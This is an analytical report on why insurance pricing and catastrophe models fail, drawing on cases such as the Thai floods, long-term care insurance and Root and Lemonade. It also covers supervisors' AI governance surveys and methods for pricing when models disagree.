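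After Hurricane Andrew, reinsurers and then primary insurers adopted catastrophe models. Florida created its state reinsurance fund in 1993 and its commission to review hurricane models in 1995. According to *The 30th anniversary of hurricane Andrew*, the home insurance market was fairly stable in most states over the next 30 years but not in Florida, most likely because of population growth, fraudulent claims and frequent lawsuits. Better models did not prevent this instability, and simulations of wind damage largely do not account for fraud or lawsuits.

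### The Thai floods of 2011

Most international insurers had no flood model for Thailand, yet they covered floods there. Large factories usually had all-risk policies, which cover every cause of damage that the contract doesn't exclude. Leaving a peril out of the model has the same effect on the price as assuming that it never causes a loss, unless an underwriter adds a charge for it by hand. Some insurers may have seen the Thai factories as a way to spread their risk. According to Lloyd's, Japanese manufacturers had moved production there partly to avoid catastrophes at home (Insurance Journal, 2012).

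The 2011 floods in Thailand left factories under several metres of water for weeks. The reinsurer Swiss Re first estimated the insured loss at $8 billion to $11 billion, according to ProgramBusiness' *Swiss Re estimates claims costs from Thailand flood at 600m*. By February 2012 the estimate had risen to $15 billion to $20 billion, and Lloyd's expected to pay $2.2 billion, its third-largest catastrophe loss in 324 years (Canadian Underwriter's *Lloyd's records third largest catastrophe loss from Thai floods* (2012)). Japan's three largest property insurers lost more than they had in the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. Even so, the catastrophes of 2011 bankrupted no company, according to Verisk's *Taking a comprehensive view of catastrophe risk worldwide*.

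Estimates were slow partly because insurers lacked data on what they covered in Thailand. They also had to assess contingent business interruption insurance, which covers the income a company loses when a supplier's factory stops. A carmaker elsewhere could claim because a Thai plant no longer sent it parts, and its insurer might have no record of the plant.

Actuarial Post's *Thai Flood Loss Shows Challenge of EM Reinsurance* points out that floods in Thailand were less rare than the region's other catastrophes in 2011. *Are you prepared for the next Thailand flood?*, by JBA, a flood modelling firm with an interest in selling models for such places, reports industry estimates that put the return period of the 2011 loss between 60 and 200 years. Those estimates imply a 5% to 15% chance of at least one such loss in a decade, which is too high to ignore.

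The usual accuracy tests would not have revealed the missing model, because there were no predictions to compare with claims. A completeness check, in which a validator compares the perils a policy covers with the perils the models include, would have revealed it. The validator could then have added up the insured value in each industrial estate. Thailand's insurance office later put the total for the affected estates at $20 billion.

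After the 2011 floods in Thailand, Swiss Re urged the industry to treat flood as a primary peril in catastrophe models, and insurers took steps to identify their unmodelled exposure. Their contracts may have improved less. Thailand flooded again in November 2025, with peak rainfall of 639 millimetres against 428 in 2011. The lawyers Johnston, Wongkaweepairot and colleagues advised insurers to review their cover for contingent business interruption and to prepare for disputes over ambiguous wording, a weakness the 2011 floods had also exposed.

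### Long-term care insurance

Long-term care insurance pays for nursing home care or help at home when people can no longer look after themselves. Customers typically buy it decades before they need it, and the insurer invests the early premiums to pay later claims. Customers who cancel get nothing back, so their premiums help pay the claims of those who keep their policies.

When US insurers launched long-term care insurance, they had little data of their own. They took cancellation rates mostly from annuities, and rates of illness and death from the general population or other kinds of insurance, according to the Chicago Fed's *The Risks of Pricing New Insurance Products* (2018). They also assumed they could keep investing at the interest rates of the time. Customers cancelled less often, lived longer and had higher care costs than expected, and interest rates fell.

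An example shows why cancellations matter so much. Suppose customers pay a fixed premium every year for 20 years and all the claims come at the end, ignoring interest and deaths. If 5% cancel each year, 36% remain to claim. If only 1% cancel, 82% remain. The insurer then collects 42% more in premiums but pays 2.3 times as much in claims, so a premium that breaks even at 5% covers only 62% of the claims at 1%.

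Penn Treaty, the tenth-largest seller of long-term care insurance, sold almost nothing else. In 2008 it had 117,000 policyholders, $1.1 billion in assets and $1.3 billion in liabilities. By 2016 it had lost about a third of its policyholders and its assets had fallen to $0.5 billion, but its liabilities had risen to $4.5 billion, partly because it had replaced its old assumptions with more realistic ones. When the company went into liquidation in March 2017, Insurance Journal reported that Pennsylvania's insurance regulator had calculated that a rescue would require average premium increases of more than 300%. Other insurers had to cover an estimated $2.3 billion to $2.6 billion of its obligations through state guaranty funds, which pay the claims of failed insurers up to a limit. About half the policyholders were expected to have claims above that limit.

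Arizona suspended Penn Treaty's licence to sell new policies in September 2001, long before the company's liquidation, according to ThinkAdvisor (2017). Supervisors still refused to let it raise its premiums, because they believed that only Penn Treaty and a few others had mispriced the product. This is a drawback of prior approval, since refusing an increase to protect customers one year can leave a larger shortfall later.

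An insurer could have found the error in cancellation rates early by comparing actual with expected cancellations. With 10,000 customers and an assumed rate of 5%, it would expect 500 cancellations in the first year, with a standard deviation of about 22, so a count of 100 would clearly show that the assumption was wrong. Overall profits would have hidden the problem, because premiums far exceed claims in the early years. The errors in claims were harder to catch. The Chicago Fed found that insurers did not have enough data until the late 2000s to conclude that their pricing assumptions were wrong. Some of the increase in claims came from the spread of assisted living facilities, which the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (2021) says raised claims to an unforeseen degree.

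Other insurers had made similar errors but had other business to absorb the losses. CNA, MetLife, Prudential, Unum and John Hancock all stopped selling long-term care insurance between 2003 and 2017. General Electric, which had reinsured other companies' long-term care policies, announced an after-tax charge of $6.2 billion in January 2018 and planned to add about $15 billion to its insurance reserves over seven years. The insurers that stayed in the market now price new policies using the experience of earlier ones. Yearly sales fell from 608,000 policies in 2000 to 104,000 in 2015, while the average annual premium rose from about $1,700 to about $2,700.

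### Merced Property and Casualty

Merced Property and Casualty was a 112-year-old insurer in California's Central Valley. Its resources were adequate only if no single fire could destroy a large share of the homes it covered. In November 2018 the Camp Fire destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that Merced had about $23 million in assets and expected to pay $64 million in claims, largely for properties there. A judge declared it insolvent in early December.

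Concentration can ruin an insurer that charges the right price. Suppose it covers 250 houses in one town, each worth $250,000 and each with a 1-in-500 chance of burning down in a given year. The average annual loss is 250 × $250,000 / 500, or $125,000, whether the houses burn independently or all at once. If they burn independently, the insurer will almost never lose more than a few in one year. If they all burn together, it has a 1-in-500 chance each year of losing $62.5 million. A test of average prices cannot distinguish the two situations.

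Merced's list of policies would have shown how many of the houses it insured were in Paradise. The validation step is again an accumulation test. The insurer draws a boundary around each town, adds up the amounts insured inside it, and compares the largest total with its capital and reinsurance. California did not yet accept catastrophe models for wildfire pricing, but this test requires neither a model nor a supervisor's permission.

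The state took over the company, and the California Insurance Guarantee Association took on its claims. California has since accepted wildfire models, so prices can reflect fire risk, but a small insurer can still cover too many houses in one place.

### Root and Lemonade

Root sells car insurance, and Lemonade sells renters, home, pet and car insurance. Both companies told investors that their technology priced risk better than traditional insurers did. Lemonade described a move "from proxy-based pricing to precision pricing", according to Carrier Management (2022). In the same season, it reported a quarterly loss ratio of 98%, up from 75.6% a year earlier. The loss ratio is claims divided by premiums, so a ratio of 98% leaves almost nothing for staff, marketing and claims handling.

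Figures from Root's *Letter to Shareholders* for 2022 and from S&P Global's (2023) analysis of statutory accounts help to separate Root's pricing from its other costs. The combined ratio is claims and expenses divided by premiums, and an insurer with a ratio above 100% loses money before investment income.

| Root, % of premiums | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 76.1 | 88.7 | 80.9 |
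| Claims handling | 10.1 | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| Combined ratio for private car insurance (S&P Global) | 186.8 | 256.8 | 277.0 |

The accounting bases differ, so the rows do not add up exactly. Root's claims and claims handling took about 91% of premiums in 2022, while its combined ratio was 277%. Most of its losses therefore came from costs other than underpriced claims, such as overheads and finding customers. The combined ratio also worsened in 2022, although the claims ratio improved.

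Inflation accounts for part of the rise in claims. The US industry's combined ratio for private car insurance was 111.8% in 2022, so insurers with conventional pricing were losing money too. Root's chief executive, Alex Timm, blamed the worst inflation in car insurance in decades and credited the company's technology with detecting it quickly. Root reported that its loss ratio fell from 94% in the last quarter of 2021 to 77% a year later. But according to its earnings call, it also made 53 rate filings in 2022, with an average increase of 37%. If claims had stayed the same and every increase had taken full effect, the ratio would have fallen to 94 / 1.37, or 69%. Price rises alone could explain the improvement, so it is not evidence that Root's model had become better at telling safe drivers from risky ones.

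Rapid growth added to the problem. New customers tend to cost more than renewing ones, partly because the people who switch to an insurer are often those it has undercharged. Root cut its marketing sharply, and by the end of 2022 renewals made up 81% of its premiums.

Lemonade argued in its *Shareholder Letter Q4 2021* (2022) that its total loss ratio had risen, even though each product's ratio was improving, because its mix of products had changed. US renters insurance had fallen from about two-thirds of the company's business to less than half in a year, while home and pet insurance, which had higher loss ratios, grew. This is arithmetically possible. For example, if renters insurance has a loss ratio of 65% and makes up two-thirds of premiums, and the other products have a ratio of 110%, the total is 80%. If the ratios improve to 62% and 105% but renters insurance shrinks to 45% of premiums,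 the total rises to about 86%. This explanation puts much of the blame on Lemonade's growth strategy instead of its model, because the company chose to expand products that it did not yet price profitably.

Lemonade also blamed inflation and slow regulators. It filed eight times more rate changes in 2022 than in 2021, but its gross loss ratio was 90% in both years, according to Carrier Management (2023). Jacobs (2022) reported that Lemonade stopped selling directly in California after failing to get approval for price increases. By then Lemonade knew its prices were too low in some places, so better detection would not have helped there.

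Monitoring might have helped earlier if both companies had compared actual with expected claims every month, separately for new and renewing customers and for each state and product. Averages hid large differences between states. In 2021 Root's loss ratio was 87.5% in Texas, 98.5% in Georgia and 103.0% in Louisiana, according to S&P Global. Fitting a model to older claims and testing it on newer ones would also have shown how much it underpriced the newer claims.

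Lemonade's gross loss ratio fell from 88% in the year to September 2023 to 64% in 2025, while its premium growth accelerated from 18% to 31%, according to its *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025*. The company credits AI models that improve as its data grow, but it also raised prices and declined to renew some policies, and the published figures do not separate these effects. In the last quarter of 2025 it had a net loss of $21.7 million after spending $53.4 million on growth, so by then growth spending accounted for the loss. Its main US insurance companies held about three times the capital at which supervisors demand a corrective plan.

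Lemonade lost $43.7 million in the third quarter of 2026 while its premiums grew by 34% (Hemenway 2026, *Insurtech Lemonade Posts $43.7M Loss for Q3*). Its gross loss ratio was rising again (Cueto 2026, *Lemonade posts premium growth but still losing money*). Root made a profit of $14.4 million in the same quarter, with a combined ratio of 97.2%, and has begun to introduce a new pricing model (Hemenway 2026, *Auto Insurer Root Reverses Q3 Loss Last Year With $14M Net Income*). Root also gave up some growth when competitors cut prices, which suggests that restraint on growth, as well as technology, contributed to its recovery.

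The public accounts of these two cases are mainly shareholder letters, earnings calls and analyses of statutory accounts. They are useful for understanding price levels, costs and growth, but they don't analyze the models in technical detail. An outsider would need predicted and actual claims for each price band, and a simpler model's predictions for the same customers, to find out whether the models themselves failed. The loss ratio alone is not enough, because a model that ranks customers perfectly by risk but charges all of them too little could produce a loss ratio of 90%.

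### What case reports can show

Case reports are good evidence of how a model can fail, and validators can design tests for the mechanisms these reports describe. Long-term care insurance shows that one wrong assumption about customers can more than double the claims an insurer faces. Merced shows that concentration alone can cause an insurer to fail.

These cases are poor evidence of how often models fail. Many insurers priced hurricane risk the same way as those that Hurricane Andrew bankrupted, and most of them survived. Several large companies also mispriced long-term care policies but could absorb the loss. A study of bankruptcies alone would miss these errors, as well as errors that overcharge customers, which can raise an insurer's profits. Root's and Lemonade's losses are visible because the companies publish accounts for shareholders. The loss from a failed pricing model in a large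 insurance group might be hidden in the group's total.

Hindsight also makes the missed checks look more decisive than they were. The same accumulation test would have raised alarms at many insurers whose towns never burned, and a manager who had seen several such alarms might reasonably have ignored the next one. Cases chosen because an insurer failed are not enough to judge how useful a check is, because that also depends on how often the check raises an alarm at insurers that do not fail.

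## What surveys and examinations say about practice

Supervisors have tried to find out how many insurers check their models properly. They have surveyed insurers and, since March 2026, asked some of them a common set of questions, often during examinations. The surveys cover many companies but collect only self-reported information. Examiners can demand documents, but they have approached far fewer insurers and published little about what they found.

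### Surveys of AI use

The NAIC has surveyed four kinds of insurer:

| Insurers | Companies surveyed | Share that use AI or machine learning, or plan to use or explore it |
|---|---|---|
| Motor | 193 | 88% |
| Home | 194 | 70% |
| Life | 161 | 58% |
| Health | 93 | 84% |

The NAIC's survey figures for American insurers overstate current use of AI, because they include companies that only had plans to use it. They also cover every part of the business, so an insurer that uses a model to sort incoming photographs counts the same as one that prices every policy with boosted trees. In Europe, EIOPA's 2024 report on digitalisation found that 50% of non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers used AI. These figures are lower than the American ones, but the NAIC also counted plans, so the comparison doesn't show that European insurers are behind.

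Surveys are even less informative about the quality of checks. An insurer that reports testing for bias may have compared approval rates between groups, or it may only have deleted race from its data, which leaves any proxies for race in place. Suppose 60 of 100 insurers test their models properly, and half of the other 40 say that they do. Then 80 insurers report proper testing, and a quarter of those reports are wrong. A supervisor could discover this with a small sample. If it picked ten of the 80 at random and asked for their test results, it would have a 95% chance of finding at least one insurer without proper tests. The random choice matters, because a supervisor that picked ten well-run companies might find nothing wrong.

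### The twelve-state pilot

The NAIC began piloting its questionnaire for examiners in March 2026 in California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The insurers in the pilot were not chosen at random. The NAIC cannot require states to take part, as Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Michael Humphreys, told a trade association in November 2025, according to NAIC (2025) minutes.

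Each state chose which insurers to question. Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that Iowa's commissioner expected ten insurers to take part. NAIC (2026) minutes from March record that most states had selected between one and ten insurers each, and two states were questioning more than ten. If the other ten states chose at least one each, the total was at least 32. Property, casualty and life insurers outnumbered health insurers. The states contacted companies before sending the questions, and coordinated their requests when a company belonged to a larger group.

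Each state could ask only for a count of AI systems or go on to ask about governance, high-risk models and data. Some states asked the questions during a financial or market conduct examination they had already planned, while others sent a separate questionnaire. According to NAIC (2026) minutes, by 1 June some states were reviewing answers and at least one had reached the questions on high-risk models, but others had sent nothing because they were waiting for a scheduled examination.

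This flexibility helped the states but makes their results hard to combine. An insurer under formal examination has more reason to answer carefully than one filling in an occasional questionnaire. A state that stops after the first count learns nothing about validation, so a good result there may only mean that the state didn't look further.

### What the examiners have reported

The NAIC's working group on big data and AI listed early lessons in its June public update: AI use varied widely between insurers and between lines of business, some questions and definitions were unclear, and insurers were eager to comment. These lessons are mostly about the questionnaire, and they don't include the share of insurers that validate their models independently or the number of wrong prices that examiners found.

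The counts may be too low. Fred Karlinsky, a lawyer who advises insurers, told the working group in June that companies may not be able to identify all their AI models. A company with a poor inventory would then report fewer systems than a company with a good one, and could look safer.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, gave the working group more detail in August, according to the minutes (NAIC 2026). Insurers typically tell Imsirovic that they do not use AI for underwriting, or that they monitor it if they do. The most common use in underwriting is to turn documents into structured data. Insurers' most consistent answer about governance is that a human is in the loop. Imsirovic hears most of this in conversation and has seen little documentation. AM Best has no formal process to collect this information, and insurers have a reason to make a good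 impression on an agency that rates them, so the account is best read as a description of what insurers say.

Imsirovic suggested evidence that would be harder to produce for show. When monitoring finds that a model has drifted, an examiner can check what the insurer did next, such as adjusting a threshold, restricting the model's use or adding human review. To check that human oversight works, the examiner can ask for a case in which somebody changed or stopped a result. Comparing a reviewer's approvals with the model's error rate would also help. If a model gives wrong advice in 2% of cases and a reviewer has approved all of its last 1,000 recommendations, the reviewer has almost certainly let errors through, since about 20 would be expected.

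Scott Kosnoff, another lawyer who advises insurers, described the same risk in March as "human drift", in which staff who are short of time or complacent come to rely too heavily on the machine. Imsirovic sees the largest weakness in how companies introduce new tools. A trial works, more people use the tool, and the company notices only later that its procedures still assume a small trial. An examiner who reads only the company's AI policy would miss this.

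### Changes to the questionnaire

The NAIC renamed the document from a "tool" to a "supplement" to reduce confusion about its purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026). At the end of August the working group presented version 5.0, which it planned to open for 30 days of public comment in September. The main changes were these:

- **Model types.** Insurers count GLMs, generative or agentic AI, and other machine learning separately. They do so once for models with a direct effect on consumers and again for models with a material financial effect.
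- **Inventory.** Examiners now explicitly request a list of models with the insurer's own risk rating for each. Previously the request was only implied.
- **Governance.** Insurers explain how they make models' decisions understandable and how they oversee vendors' models. They also give the document and page that support each answer on the checklist.
- **Consumer effects.** For AI systems that directly affect consumers, insurers report whether a person is involved, how they find and fix errors, and whether they cut staff when they introduced the system.

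The first change settles whether GLMs are in scope. The supplement now describes them as a machine learning technique that can also discriminate unfairly. An insurer that uses only GLMs can no longer leave the whole form blank, although the examiner may decide to stop after the first answers. This is sensible because postcode can act as a proxy for race in a GLM just as it can in a boosted tree.

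The inventory may matter more. Insurers set their own criteria for "high-risk", so a company that rates its motor tariff as moderate could previously have left it out of the detailed questions. With the full list, an examiner can notice the tariff and ask about it. However, the supplement defines inherent risk as the risk of economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting before controls, so a model that overcharges customers without costing the insurer anything could receive a low rating. An examiner would need to read the rating alongside the inventory's separate entry for the model's effect on consumers.

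A materiality threshold can also miss harm to consumers. The supplement defines materiality as the dollar amount above which an examiner's view of the insurer's finances would change. Suppose an insurer sets the threshold at $20 million and one of its models overcharges 100,000 drivers by $50 a year each. The total is $5 million a year, well below the threshold. The separate count of models with direct consumer impact would still include this one, but would not show that its prices are wrong.

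Customer complaints could give such a hint. In November 2025 the working group removed questions about consumer complaints from the first part of the form after receiving comments, although the supervisors still thought the information important. The version 5.0 checklist covers whether the insurer identifies, tracks and addresses complaints caused by AI, but not how many it has received.

### Insurers' objections

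Hilton reported that trade groups heavily criticized the project. Some of their objections were about clarity. At a June meeting, a representative of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies called for clearer definitions and a tighter scope, and asked whether simple predictive or rules-based models were included. Mary Jane Wilson-Bilik, a lawyer on the panel, said companies found some questions in financial examinations better suited to consumer protection, and wondered whether one form could serve both purposes. These criticisms are fair, and supervisors have as much reason as insurers to fix the problem. If one insurer counts its pricing system as one model and another counts the 30 regressions inside its own, supervisors cannot compare their totals.

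Other objections were about the burden on insurers. America's Health Insurance Plans, a trade association, asked in November 2025 whether several commissioners might examine different companies in one group at the same time. Anthony Habayeb, whose company Monitaur sells AI governance software, told the working group that the work is harder for smaller and regional insurers, which have fewer full-time staff to do it. Version 5.0 reduces the burden somewhat by letting an insurer offer its existing inventory in place of the first form and letting a state accept answers already given to another state if they are still current.

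The American Property Casualty Insurance Association pressed the working group on confidentiality. Pennsylvania and Iowa replied that the laws governing their examinations would protect insurers' answers. The supplement creates no protection, so whether the answers stay confidential depends on the authority under which a state sends the questions. Confidentiality probably makes insurers more candid, and it keeps their pricing methods from competitors. But it also prevents customers and researchers from checking whether supervisors acted on what they learned. States could reduce this problem by publishing totals, such as the number of insurers that could not produce a validation report, without naming any company.

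The timetable left little time to use the pilot's results. The working group drafted version 5.0 from comments received by 1 August, while the states were still collecting answers. The survey of participating companies was open until 30 September, so only version 6.0, with a 14-day comment period, could draw on the complete survey. The NAIC warned that some states might not finish on time. The working group planned to consider version 7.0 for adoption at the national meeting, which NAIC's *Events & Meetings* (2026) lists for 14 to 17 November in Dallas. Adoption would give states a common form for the exhibits, but using them is optional.

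### California and Connecticut

California is one of two pilot states that are also acting separately. Its insurance department announced its Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Survey in November 2026. According to Insurance Journal, the survey covers how insurers use and govern AI, the role of vendors and how AI affects insurers' operations. Answers are due on 30 December, and a public online workshop on 15 December is open to insurers, consumers, researchers and technology developers. The department will use the survey and workshop to decide whether it needs further safeguards or guidance.

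The workshop may reveal problems that the survey cannot, because consumers can describe decisions they could not get explained or corrected. But people who attend a workshop are not typical customers, and few would know if a model had overcharged them. Connecticut's proposal for continuing tests, which Rodriguez reported in December, would address that gap better if examiners also reviewed the results.

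### Drift in approved capital models

Capital models provide a different kind of evidence because supervisors receive figures from the same insurers every year. Britain's PRA has warned of what it calls model drift, in which insurers' approved models require less capital over time. Its concern is that insurers' repeated changes to these models mostly lower the requirement. Drift in a pricing model, by contrast, means that conditions change while the model stays the same.

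An insurer's capital requirement can drift downward without any dishonesty. Suppose that every year an insurer finds one error that overstates its requirement by 3% and another that understates it by 3%. It corrects the first kind immediately, since that frees money, but corrects only half of the second kind because staff want more evidence first. After five years the requirement and the capital the insurer holds have both fallen by about 8% (0.97⁵ × 1.03²·⁵ ≈ 0.92), although the errors were balanced and each correction would have looked reasonable to a reviewer.

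To detect models becoming more lenient, the PRA asked insurers with approved models to keep reporting the capital the standard formula would require. Selling fewer policies should lower both the model's figure and the formula's. If only the model's figure falls, the model has become more lenient relative to the formula, which the insurer cannot adjust.

A falling ratio can have innocent explanations. The insurer may have bought a type of reinsurance that the standard formula recognizes poorly, or moved into business that is safer than the formula assumes. It may also have started with a deliberately cautious model to win approval, then made it less cautious as data accumulated. Changes in interest rates can also affect the model and the standard formula differently. The supervisor can separate some of these causes by running old and new versions of the model on the same policies and reinsurance,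 so that any difference comes from the model. The test does not show which version is right, because 1-in-200-year losses are too rare to check the results against. The insurer would still have to justify each change that lowered the figure and show which proposed increases it had rejected or postponed.

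## Pricing when models disagree and probabilities are unreliable

Several models can pass all of an insurer's validation checks and still produce different loss estimates, as Florida's accepted hurricane models do, but the insurer has to charge a single price. Suppose it covers 20,000 coastal houses for $300,000 each, and three accepted models estimate the portfolio's average annual loss at $40 million, $60 million and $100 million. That is $2,000, $3,000 or $5,000 per house, before expenses and a margin. The storm record is too short to show which model is best, so the probabilities themselves are uncertain, which economists call ambiguity.

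### Averaging the models

The simplest approach is to average the models' estimates, which gives $66.7 million, or $3,333 per house. This is the insurer's expected loss if it thinks each model is equally likely to be right. In that case, an insurer that cares only about expected profit needs no other figure for claims.

Modelling firms often weight the models by how well each one reproduces past seasons that it was not fitted to. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20% on the low, middle and high models, the average is $58 million, and with the weights reversed it is $76 million. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021) argue in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* that there are too few major hurricanes on record to settle the weights.

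The result also depends on which of the dozens of scoring methods the firm uses to measure skill. The popular Brier score squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). In a year without a disaster, a model that gave it a 0.5% probability scores 0.000025, and one that gave it 1% scores 0.0001. The scores are almost identical, although the second model's price would be twice the first's.

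Equal weights avoid the scoring problem, but the answer then depends on what counts as a separate model. If the vendor of the $100 million model releases a variant that also gives $100 million, the average rises to $75 million without any new information about hurricanes. Real collections contain many such variants. Roussos and colleagues describe 13 hurricane frequency models that Moody's RMS combined. Twelve of them are variants of two basic methods, with different treatments of ocean temperatures and of a suspected cycle in Atlantic storms. These twelve are not independent, since they draw on much the same storm record. Climate Extremes' *How to avoid overconfidence in climate model ensembles* makes the same point about climate models, whose agreement is a sign of robustness only if the models are independent.

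An average also doesn't show how much the models disagree. Models that gave $65 million, $66 million and $69 million would have the same average as the three in the example, but the insurer could be much more confident in that average.

To set its capital, the insurer also needs a 1-in-200 loss, and it can combine the models' estimates in two ways. It can average the losses. If the models' 1-in-200 losses are $600 million, $900 million and $1.5 billion, the average is $1 billion. Or it can average the models' yearly probabilities of a loss above $1 billion. If these are 0.1%, 0.4% and 1.3%, the average is 0.6%, which is more than 1 in 200 (0.5%), so the 1-in-200 loss by this method is larger than $1 billion. If the last probability were 0.8%, the average would be 0.43% and the 1-in-200 loss would be smaller than $1 billion.

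### Adding a loading for ambiguity

Many insurers charge more than the average when they distrust it, and the extra is called an ambiguity loading. One rule sets the price halfway between the average and the worst case, which gives $83.3 million, or $4,167 per house. There is no evidence for choosing halfway over another point. Insurers told Roussos and colleagues that managers with little knowledge of the modelling often choose the loading multiplier.

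An insurer has good reason to add some loading even if it does not dislike ambiguity, because winning a customer is a sign that its price may be too low. Suppose three insurers each price from a different model and customers buy the cheapest policy. The insurer whose model estimates $40 million wins the business, and if the true figure is $66.7 million, it loses $26.7 million a year on average.

Dietz and Walker (2017), in *Ambiguity and Insurance*, justify the loading through capital. Their insurer maximizes profit but must keep its probability of ruin low, and it has a range of estimates of that probability. If its policies are more ambiguous, it generally needs at least as much capital, and investors want a return on that capital. In a simple version of their rule,

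capital = α × highest estimate of the 1-in-200 loss + (1 − α) × lowest estimate

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how much weight the insurer puts on the worst case. The expected loss stays at the average of $66.7 million. If investors want 5% a year, the results for the example are:

| Rule for capital | Capital | Yearly cost of capital | Expected loss plus cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate (α = 0) | $600 million | $30 million | $96.7 million |
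| Average of the three models | $1 billion | $50 million | $116.7 million |
| α = 0.5 | $1.05 billion | $52.5 million | $119.2 million |
| Highest estimate (α = 1) | $1.5 billion | $75 million | $141.7 million |

An insurer that averages the three models is therefore slightly less cautious than one that weights the best and worst cases equally, and its managers may not realize this. The rule's main weakness is that it uses only the two extreme models. If a fourth vendor put the 1-in-200 loss at $3 billion, the capital at α = 0.5 would rise from $1.05 billion to $1.8 billion. An insurer could avoid the increase by not licensing the fourth model.

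Loading the expected loss can also conflict with the law. Florida forbids insurers from adjusting an accepted model's results, so an insurer there probably could not file $83.3 million as its expected hurricane loss.

### What underwriters do in experiments

Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, asked economically sophisticated people, including professional actuaries, to price cover both as insurers and as customers. When losses were unlikely, people in both roles were averse to ambiguity, especially those playing insurers. This aversion weakened as losses became more likely. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, surveyed actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers and found all three groups averse to ambiguity. Concern about insolvency seemed to influence their prices.

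Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, tested whether the kind of ambiguity matters. They asked 80 US insurance professionals, mostly actuaries, to price cover for houses that would each cost $100,000 if a flood, hurricane or fire damaged them. Two modelling firms supplied the yearly probability of damage, in one of three ways:

- Both firms said 1%.
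- Both firms gave a range from 0.5% to 2%.
- One firm said 0.5% and the other said 2%.

Average premiums for one year were 25% higher when the firms agreed on a range than when they agreed on 1%, and 30% higher when they disagreed. The difference between these two increases was not statistically significant.

The increases are hard to interpret because a respondent who simply averaged the 0.5% and 2% forecasts to get 1.25% would also have charged 25% more, without any aversion to ambiguity. Cabantous and colleagues ran a second test to allow for this, but they give its expected loss as $1,125, whereas 1.25% of $100,000 is $1,250. The median premiums are better evidence, because they were 50% to 92.5% higher in the ambiguous cases, which is more than averaging can explain. About half the respondents charged more in both ambiguous cases and a fifth did so in only one, so more than a quarter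 added no loading.

Fire was an exception, with premiums 8% lower when the firms disagreed than when they agreed on a range. Insurers have plenty of fire data and expect experts to agree. In the fire scenario, 58% of respondents thought both firms had done their work very well when both estimated 1%, but only 20% did when the firms disagreed. Some respondents may have discounted one of the forecasts in response.

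All these experiments used hypothetical policies, and the respondents faced no competitors who might undercut them. The experiments are good evidence that insurance professionals want to charge more under ambiguity, but weaker evidence of how much more customers actually pay.

### Matching caution to the stakes

Averages and fixed loadings treat every decision alike. The confidence approach, which the decision theorist Brian Hill developed and Roussos and colleagues adapted to collections of models, uses a wider set of estimates when more is at stake. In the example it works like this:

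1. The insurer arranges its estimates in nested ranges. Suppose it has reason to think the $60 million model is the best, and that running this model with other plausible settings gives $50 million to $75 million. The narrowest estimate is then $60 million alone, the next is the range from $50 million to $75 million, and the widest runs from $40 million to $100 million.
2. It decides how much confidence each estimate deserves, here low, medium and high. A wide range always deserves at least as much confidence as a narrower one inside it, because it is harder for the wide range to be wrong.
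3. It rates the stakes and applies a policy, set in advance, on how much confidence such a decision requires.
4. It prices with the worst estimate in the range it has selected.

A global insurer with 1% of its business in these houses might accept low confidence. An insurer that covers only these houses could fail if the price is wrong, so it might require high confidence.

| Method | Expected loss used in the price | Per house |
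|---|---|---|
| Confidence approach, low stakes | $60 million | $3,000 |
| Average | $66.7 million | $3,333 |
| Confidence approach, medium stakes | $75 million | $3,750 |
| Average plus half the gap to the worst case | $83.3 million | $4,167 |
| Confidence approach, high stakes | $100 million | $5,000 |

Roussos and colleagues illustrate the confidence approach with a $100,000 policy that pays if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale. Ten invented models put the yearly probability between 0.61% and 0.92%, with a weighted average of 0.72%. At medium confidence the insurer uses 0.76%. With a 5% cost of capital, the minimum price is $5,720 with the average, $5,760 with the confidence approach and $6,440 if a nervous manager doubles the average probability. They conclude that the confidence approach adds some caution at much lower cost than the manager's rule. That advantage depends on the manager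 doubling the probability, because raising it by 5% would give almost the same price as the confidence approach.

If 20 such policies share the capital cost of one, the calculated confidence price falls to $1,010. This works only if no two policies pay in the same year. If all 20 insured Fort Lauderdale, one storm would trigger all of them.

One objection is that worst-case pricing may leave nobody able to buy insurance. At high stakes, the insurer charges each household $1,667 more than the average, and many would reduce their cover or go without. Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, agrees that pricing against every plausible model can produce premiums that are not commercially viable, and gives this as the reason to vary the set of models with the stakes. He adds that a single insurer usually has to accept the market price and mainly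 decides how much to sell. If the market price covers $80 million of expected losses, the global insurer should sell plenty of policies and the local insurer few or none, so that the insurer better able to survive an error covers most or all of the houses.

Another objection is that the insurer's caution is as arbitrary as the weights in an average. Roussos and colleagues reply that a firm can set its caution once and apply it to every decision, and that managers can debate how much risk to run more easily than they can debate scoring rules. This is a fair reply, but how the insurer ranks the models is still a problem. If it ranked the $100 million model second, its middle range would run from $60 million to $100 million, and the medium-stakes figure would be $100 million instead of $75 million.

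The true figure may also lie outside the range of the models' estimates. Roussos and colleagues accept that when models cover only part of the uncertainty, even their full range may deserve low confidence. An insurer with a lot at stake would then need a figure above $100 million, but could not use the models to work out how far above.

### When every insurer uses the same models

A pricing method that is right for one insurer can be dangerous if the whole industry uses it. Suppose the true average annual loss is $100 million. If all insurers use the average of the three models, they all charge a third too little. If each insurer instead relies on one of the three, those using the lower models lose even more, but those using the $100 million model charge enough and are more likely to stay in business to pay claims and sell new policies.

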